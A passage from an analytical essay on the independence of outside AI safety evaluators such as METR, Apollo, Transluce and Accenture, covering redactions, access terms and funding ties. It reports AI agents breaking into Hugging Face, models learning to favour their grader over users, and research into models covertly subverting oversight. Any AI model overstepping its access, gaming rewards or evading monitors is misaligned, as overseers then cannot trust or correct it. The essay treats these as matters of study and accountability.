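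The redacted reasoning matters for Anthropic's own safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- Overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- AI is a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

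Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently" do so. Outsiders can test the first condition, at least roughly, against the published index. METR's finding about training compute helps them assess the second, but they have to take much of the rest on trust.

Readers also have to rely on METR's judgment, which METR itself said they had to do "much more than would be ideal". METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If Anthropic had redacted one decisive measurement instead, readers would only need to trust that METR had reported it accurately.

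### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic told METR that it had made the redactions to protect confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. According to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

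The reason is hard to dismiss, because evidence about why research is speeding up will inevitably include methods for speeding it up. The most informative evidence would therefore probably be the most sensitive, even if Anthropic had nothing to hide. A company that worries about an AI race also has a safety reason not to help its rivals go faster.

But the same reason could also cover embarrassing material. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out. Only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge whether Anthropic applied its reason narrowly. METR has read them, and in 2025 it said whether Anthropic's redactions to the sabotage report were justified. A similar judgment on the November redactions would help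 readers without revealing any secrets.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. Legislators who read the unredacted report in confidence could judge the redactions without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors, if they had staff who could understand the evidence.

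### Cotra's standard

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, proposed a standard that the assessment only partly meets. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, evaluators should spend less effort checking them and more on producing new evidence. They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can. In Cotra's view, outside scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

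Cotra expects several benefits from this. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who stand to gain much less from rapid progress could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also tell more easily which evaluators are good, since they can't distinguish a rigorous investigation from a friendly one when the evaluator reports only a verdict.

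METR got fairly close to this standard when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret it about as well as Cotra could. Readers can't interpret the Anthropic assessment that well while most of its best evidence is missing.

Cotra wants companies to learn from what evaluators publish about their rivals, but Anthropic redacted material because its rivals might learn from it. An evaluator can satisfy both if it can separate safety methods from methods of building better models. Separating them is probably manageable in a report about how a company monitors its agents, but much harder in one about why the company's research is accelerating.

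When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, it said that evaluators would share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions. It also said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The assessment probably narrowed that gap, but deeper access also means that METR now knows a good deal that the public doesn't.

### Criticism that Anthropic let through

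METR has published several findings that an evaluator trying to please the companies would have softened. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is close to what METR reported in November.

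METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published both its original review and a version updated for the changes Anthropic planned to make to its report, and recommended that people read the original review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion to the November assessment, was also critical. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The comparison between the public and private estimates of acceleration is even better evidence of tolerance, because Anthropic could have redacted the private figures and chose not to.

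On 20 October METR published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. They described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They expected METR to have different terms in future.

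Sixteen days later Anthropic had a weaker right to redact non-public information, but used it to remove most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment. So a company's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it will cut. How much METR had learned seems to have mattered more in these two cases.

### Findings that nobody sees

Published criticism is an unreliable basis for judging an evaluator, because the company helps decide which criticism appears. Suppose an evaluator completes ten reviews, seven mild and three severe, and the company vetoes two of the severe ones. The public sees eight reviews, one of them severe, and each may truthfully carry a note that the company made no redactions. A reader might conclude that the company tolerates criticism well, even though it blocked most of the severe reviews. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed anything by METR, but under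 terms like these, outsiders might never find out if it had.

The November terms are better in this respect because METR can say that something is missing. Readers still can't tell which questions METR never asked. An evaluator might not ask a question because it expects a refusal, doesn't want to annoy the company, or doesn't know the relevant records exist, like the academics who didn't know what other data Facebook was using.

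A company's request sometimes narrows the questions METR examines. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out, though it had made that kind of judgment about the sabotage report a few months earlier. Both reviews accurately describe what they cover, but a reader who saw only the later review would not have known that METR could have gone further.

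METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, and Anthropic has not cut off METR's access in response. But published criticism can't show how many findings METR softened, if any, or how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major product.

### Gyges's objections

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know they could lose it if they don't "play nice". Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight. Anthropic would still have chosen the auditor, as companies do, but could not have removed it as soon as it reported a finding Anthropic disliked.

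Gyges considers METR's social closeness to the people it evaluates the most serious objection, ahead of revocable access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges credits METR for being candid about this but argues that an accounting firm with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also traces links between Anthropic and some of METR's past funding.

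Social ties don't fit either kind of dependence. Replacing the free tokens with donations would not affect them, and neither would a law guaranteeing access. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Gyges would like METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which seems reasonable and fairly cheap.

Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The acceleration assessment suggests that a small team can still learn a lot about one well-chosen question. Gyges's point is stronger for the broader job that Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators, because a few people could easily miss a broken safety commitment in a company that size, however good their access.

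### The case for accepting limited access

No law obliged Anthropic to give METR access in August 2026, so METR's realistic alternative to accepting the company's terms was to refuse them and learn much less. Had METR refused, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own statement that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

The access also changed the evaluators' minds. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected it, since people inside the laboratories had been warning of it loudly. But most outsiders cannot tell such warnings from marketing, and it helps somewhat when a sceptical evaluator is convinced after working inside the companies.

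Some limits are also justified, because an evaluator that holds a laboratory's secrets is a target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but a laboratory could reasonably worry that a later attempt would succeed.

An evaluator that accepts such limits can at least describe them, so that readers know which conclusions to discount. Disclosure may also help improve the terms. In May, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. In that pilot, it mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant, but in November it published a table of the important evidence affected. METR's account of the pilot may have helped bring about the change, though Anthropic also had political reasons to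 offer more after September.

The strongest reason for METR to refuse voluntary access would be that its presence makes such access look like real oversight. Gyges fears this, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors gives the fear some basis. METR can reduce the risk by correcting people who overstate its role, as it did when people said it had audited GPT-4. Cotra doesn't treat voluntary access as enough either, and expects the industry will probably need shared technical standards enforced on every company. Developing those standards requires evidence about what laboratories do now, and without a legal right of access, evaluators can get much of that evidence only on the laboratories' terms.

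## Evaluators with commercial ties: Accenture, Apollo, Goodfire and Epoch AI

METR refuses company money, so a laboratory can put pressure on it mainly through access. Other evaluators have closer ties to the laboratories through contracts, partnerships or products. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, both agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a mathematics test with OpenAI's money, and OpenAI received the test and most of its answers.

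### FrontierMath, where the funder had the answers

Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a collection of original problems in advanced mathematics, in November 2024. Some of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept them private, because a model that has seen a problem and its answer in training may get it right without being able to solve it. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

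On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but few people noticed until a post on LessWrong drew attention to it in January 2025. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had most of the solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the organization should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch had told some of them that a laboratory was paying, but not which one. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, contacted six contributors and reported that none had known about OpenAI's special access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

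Evaluators usually need access to something a laboratory controls, but OpenAI, which funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, also had access to problems and answers that Epoch should have controlled. Epoch has since tested several companies' models on the problems and published the scores, so the funding did not give OpenAI a veto. However, OpenAI's rivals were tested without the access to the answers that OpenAI had.

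OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Even under a written promise, a developer that has the problems and solutions could use them to choose between two versions of a model, or to decide what other mathematics to train on. Either could raise the score without any FrontierMath problem entering the training data.

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would get the questions, which it needs to run a model on them, but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest having the solutions had helped. The check is fairly weak. If a model scored about 25% on 250 ordinary problems, its score on the 50 held-out problems would have to be about 13 percentage points lower for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The held-out set could expose a model that had memorised the answers, but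 it could easily miss a smaller advantage.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. There are several innocent explanations for the gap. The public model was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its best score, and the two tests used different selections of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. So the comparison doesn't establish whether OpenAI's access to the problems made any difference.

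### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and Accenture announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic from inside the company. Each expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years, but that money is for evaluation capacity generally, so the figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding this kind of work, and paid because it wanted the work to start before one existed.

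Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products with Claude. Accenture helps large organisations choose and deploy AI systems.

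Accenture could therefore lose money by reporting that Claude was dangerous, even if Anthropic paid every evaluation invoice, because Accenture's clients might stop buying Claude projects. The withdrawal test would miss that loss because the money comes from those clients, not Anthropic.

Ernst & Young's work for the software company PeopleSoft in the 1990s is a close precedent from company auditing. The accounting firm audited PeopleSoft while earning consulting fees from installing PeopleSoft's products for other clients. American rules forbid direct business relationships between auditors and the companies they audit, and in 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred the firm from taking on new public audit clients for six months. If similar rules applied to AI evaluators, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and installing Claude.

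Accenture is somewhat less dependent on Anthropic's success because it is also a partner of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. It signed a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If clients lost confidence in Claude, some would presumably ask Accenture to install OpenAI's models instead. The OpenAI deal wouldn't protect Accenture from a finding that put clients off advanced AI altogether. It also means that Accenture will be learning Anthropic's secrets while it has a stake in OpenAI's sales.

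### OpenAI's four assessors

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gave narrower tasks to four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names them as Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Depending on the task, they get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. According to the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these can include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

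| | What it examines | Payment from OpenAI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo** | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Unclear | Two reports, after redactions |
| **Goodfire** | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Unclear | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | None, under METR's funding policy | Findings, after redactions |
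| **Transluce** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, but free computing, devices and workspace | Results on released models only, after redactions |

Goodfire's task is the least like an audit. OpenAI said its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to monitor and debug training and to make models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading laboratories, would probably call it supplementation, its term for outside help that adds expertise or staff to a company's own assessments. The Forum says such work is less about evaluating safety claims. Goodfire's work can be very useful to OpenAI, and perhaps to everyone else, but it gives the public little reason to trust OpenAI's claims unless Goodfire publishes what it finds.

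According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Giving up that much money to stay separate could count as evidence of Goodfire's independence. But a company that has attracted one offer of that size may hope for another, and a damaging report on OpenAI would probably not help its chances. That incentive doesn't depend on fee income or access, and is closer to the staff equity problem.

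METR's task is closer to an independent search for faults. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI chose the run and agreed to the access, but METR can decide what to look for and change direction as it learns more. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR project, which would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

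Transluce will instead check whether OpenAI's own tests would catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, as the list of scope limitations discussed earlier would require.

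Its publication terms are tighter in one important respect, because Transluce can't publish any results about the internal-only model, even alarming ones. It can give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disagreements over access or redactions to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of OpenAI's governance. This is better than having no one outside the research team read the full findings, but customers and governments would still have to wait for them until OpenAI released the model, if it ever did.

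### Apollo's argument for deeper access

Apollo had asked for much more than a short project. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm while the company is still using it internally. It also argued that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model. As an example, Apollo cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo said that the problem arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test.

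Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and report publicly on whether the evidence supports them. The design borrows partly from auditing in other industries. A specific claim makes it harder for an assessor to conclude with vague reassurance. It also makes missing access easier to spot, because readers can ask what evidence the claim would need. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

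Apollo applied this design to what it calls subversion, where a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. It listed four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently before continuing to build frontier models, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). These became the basis of its work at OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward the model for subversion.
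2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. No model has attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
4. If a model's reasoning turned towards subversion, the company would detect it.

Checking these claims requires different kinds of access. The first requires training data and records of the rewards. Apollo could investigate the second with a model and enough computing power. The third requires logs of what the company's models have done. The fourth depends partly on the others, because a monitor that works in tests may not have been switched on everywhere.

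The third claim is also much easier to disprove than to confirm. One clear attempt at subversion would refute it, but finding none in a sample of logs proves little unless the sample is large. Suppose there were five attempts, scattered at random, and Apollo could see a tenth of the logs. Even if it recognised every attempt it saw, there would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that it saw none and could truthfully report that it had found no subversion.

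### What Apollo may repeat

Under the November agreement, a six-person Apollo team would work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to publicly explain the limits of its work was an essential part of the deal. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

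OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. The rule against removing unfavourable findings is valuable but could be hard to enforce, because evidence of a serious fault will often contain confidential details.

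Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for part of a training run, Apollo might be able to establish this from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

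The rule is reasonable in that engineers can be wrong, especially about systems they don't run, and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. But employees also know things that nobody wrote down, and Apollo may be able to publish those only if OpenAI confirms them. British company auditors have a legal right to employees' explanations, while Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what its staff have told Apollo.

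OpenAI also controls whom Apollo may speak to freely. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem quietly will probably not go to Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

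### One part of one model

Less than three weeks into the agreement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what it covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

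In its announcement, OpenAI promised only "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first stage, so it may believe it is keeping to the agreement. But the four claims cover more than one model, and they cover the models' use inside the company as well as their training. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could investigate part of the first claim and would have very little evidence on the third. The disagreement is about whether both sides agreed to these limits from the start or OpenAI imposed them afterwards. American audit rules would treat the first case as a narrow job and the second as a scope limitation.

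The dispute also shows that Apollo is willing to criticise OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's cooperation. But an evaluator that has too little access to do its job has less to lose by complaining about it. It would be more impressive if Apollo published an equally blunt finding about one of OpenAI's models after getting everything it had asked for.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives a useful standard for judging what followed. It describes employee-like access as covering a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate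 concerns.

OpenAI's first phase has some of this, including an escalation route for Transluce, but it consists of separate projects instead of continuous assessment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. By reading Slack, the assessors could have learned of documents they didn't know to ask for. The academics on the Facebook election study also didn't know what to ask for.

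Mowshowitz accepted that the programme might meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He still welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible assessors and nobody had forced it to.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's agreement partly supports that expectation, since both sides intend a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

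Starting small is sensible when nobody has done this before, and giving four organisations full access to a laboratory's systems would be a real security risk. But OpenAI's reply doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when the lack of standards and the security risk were just as obvious. This gives evaluators reason to wait for a contract before planning their staff and budgets around a company's promises.

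### The dismissed researchers

Between the pledge and the first agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, accusing them of sharing confidential information with METR. According to NPR, the employees later said they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its programme in November, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to drop the promise quietly.

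Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have been responding to a real breach of confidentiality while also retreating from the pledge. A laboratory that ignored such breaches would soon have to stop sharing secrets with evaluators. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the employees shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A technical contact's job is to pass internal information to outsiders, so the line between authorised and unauthorised sharing is especially important and probably easy to misjudge.

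Whatever the truth, other employees now have a reason to be careful when they talk to evaluators. Even though METR doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, it can still learn less because the people who explain OpenAI's systems to it rely on OpenAI for their salaries. The approved list and the rule on employee statements may make the boundary clearer to staff, but they do so by giving OpenAI more control over what evaluators hear.

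### What the companies say about payment

OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment to every outside assessor. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this can be direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and some assessors decline. OpenAI argues that assessors need stable funding, and says that payment never depends on the results.

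Transluce is not accepting payment, and METR's policy rules it out. Apollo's summary of its disclosure terms covers redactions and employee statements but not fees, so it's unclear whether Apollo accepted one. In December 2024, Apollo was seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists and said that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). By then it had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting others with Amazon and Microsoft, which made it less dependent on any one laboratory.

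Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. This might give it a commercial reason to be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, since an evaluator that sells monitoring could benefit from finding that a laboratory's own monitoring is poor. There is no evidence that this has influenced Apollo.

A promise that payment won't depend on results prevents only the crudest pressure. OpenAI can still pay in full for a critical report and hire a different evaluator next time, just as the plants in Gujarat could replace their pollution auditors.

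The Frontier Model Forum lists independence of judgment among the characteristics of an effective assessment, along with technical rigour, clear methods and suitable expertise. The executive summary of its report on third-party assessments says developers may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the choice with the companies. It does not discuss who should pay or how to protect an assessor's judgment from the payer.

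OpenAI's standard contracts have given it more control than its payment policy suggests. The excerpts it published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing, and treated both the assessor's work and the contract's terms as confidential. An assessor under such a contract might not have been able to tell readers how much control OpenAI had. Apollo's right to describe its conditions and Transluce's decision to publish its terms before starting work are both improvements.

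In September 2026 OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because attackers gain nothing from it and customers may want to know at once.

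### Has money changed a result?

None of the published findings about these four organisations shows that a laboratory's money changed an evaluation. FrontierMath comes closest, but the main concern there is that OpenAI got the answers by funding the benchmark. Nobody has suggested that Epoch marked o3 generously in return for the money, and Epoch later published a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had.

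Apollo's record is also some evidence that it has not simply been captured by the companies it evaluates. Its joint research with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. That result is uncomfortable for OpenAI, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning. But joint research is different from judging whether OpenAI's models are safe, and a company may tolerate a general scientific finding more readily than a verdict on its latest product.

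The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone has been in a position to collect it, and there is no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks. OpenAI's four assessors are studying different questions with different access, so if the unpaid ones are more critical, the difference in their tasks could explain it. A fair comparison would need paid and unpaid assessors to answer the same question about the same model using the same records, preferably with payment assigned at random.

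The Frontier Model Forum already recommends something similar, but to confirm that the company's figures are right. It suggests that outside assessors repeat important tests, especially where a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. A laboratory could ask two organisations to do this separately and publish both sets of results. The Forum warns that replication is expensive and that models don't always give the same answer twice, so small differences would mean little.

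## Evaluators' donors and their stakes in AI companies

An evaluator that turns down a laboratory's money has to raise money elsewhere. Several of the wealthy donors who fund AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic. An evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic can therefore still find it easier to raise funds when Anthropic does well. This indirect financial dependence is hard to measure because few donors or evaluators publish enough about their finances.

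### The funders behind 75 system cards

System cards are the safety reports that laboratories publish with their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study, matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, the laboratories had done 68% internally, and other organisations had done the remaining 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different companies' cards, and in some cases the developers were funding them.

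The rest of the money came largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Some funders would recur even if evaluators drew their funders at random, so the researchers compared the actual funding with random allocation and found it significantly more concentrated. That test is fairly easy to pass, because few donors care about testing AI models for danger and the field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies.

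The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a three-month investigation. A record that a foundation paid for a test doesn't show which shares the foundation owns or whether the money affected the result.

### Bak-Coleman's argument

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, said in an open letter that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned whether the Forum's members meet that description. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that help to create evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how donations can do the most good.

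One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a research institute that effective altruist donors support. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity with an oil investor's money paid the groups that checked on BP and Shell, and whether passing the money through a nonprofit would remove the influence. Bak-Coleman also cites the tobacco company Philip Morris, which funded a foundation for a "smoke-free world", and Cochrane's review of industry-sponsored drug trials.

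The oil example is a fair test of intuition, but the Philip Morris and Cochrane examples are weaker comparisons, because neither shows what happens when the money comes from a charity that owns shares. Philip Morris paid its foundation directly, and Cochrane compared trials that drug companies sponsored with other trials. Some of the AI donors were also worried about AI before they had any stake in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped give $1 million for reducing AI risk about a decade ago, according to Forbes, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

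### Who bought the shares

Anthropic named its early backers when it announced that $124 million funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. Three of these investors have a charitable connection to METR:

| Investor in 2021 | Where the giving goes through | Connection to METR |
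|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient Giving advises | Coefficient funded METR's former parent, and a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others | METR has received donations on the fund's recommendation |
| Eric Schmidt | Schmidt Sciences | METR lists it as a donor |

The announcement shows who bought shares in 2021 but not whether they still hold them. Forbes reported that in early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle, and that neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, also reports the transfer. The $30 million that their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 was a grant.

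The stake has probably grown a great deal. Anthropic's valuation rose from $60 billion in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025) to $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Shares worth $500 million at the first valuation would be worth about $8 billion at the second, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. If the Forbes estimate describes the stake's value when it was published in November 2025, the stake would now be worth much less than $8 billion.

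Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion and says it makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, before the transfer, according to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page. If Bass's figure is right and Anthropic failed, the foundation would lose roughly half its assets but would still be one of the largest funders in the field. So Bass's conclusion that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did doesn't follow, at least for Good Ventures.

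### What moving the shares to a charity changes

Tuna told Forbes that the couple wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Because a charity now owns the shares, they no longer stand to profit from them personally. But the transfer doesn't make an evaluator that relies on their grants less dependent on Anthropic, and could make it slightly more so, because a fall in the share price now directly reduces the money set aside for giving. Selling the shares and buying unrelated assets would reduce the dependence.

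Suppose a foundation provides 30% of an evaluator's budget and has half its assets in one laboratory's shares. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report and the shares fall by 20%, the foundation loses 10% of its assets. If it then cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses 3% of its budget. If the foundation's trustees are angry enough to end the grant, the evaluator loses all 30%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a fall in the share price alone is a weak threat to an evaluator, and that it matters more whether a donor would punish an evaluator for a finding.

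### METR's donors and its rules on gifts

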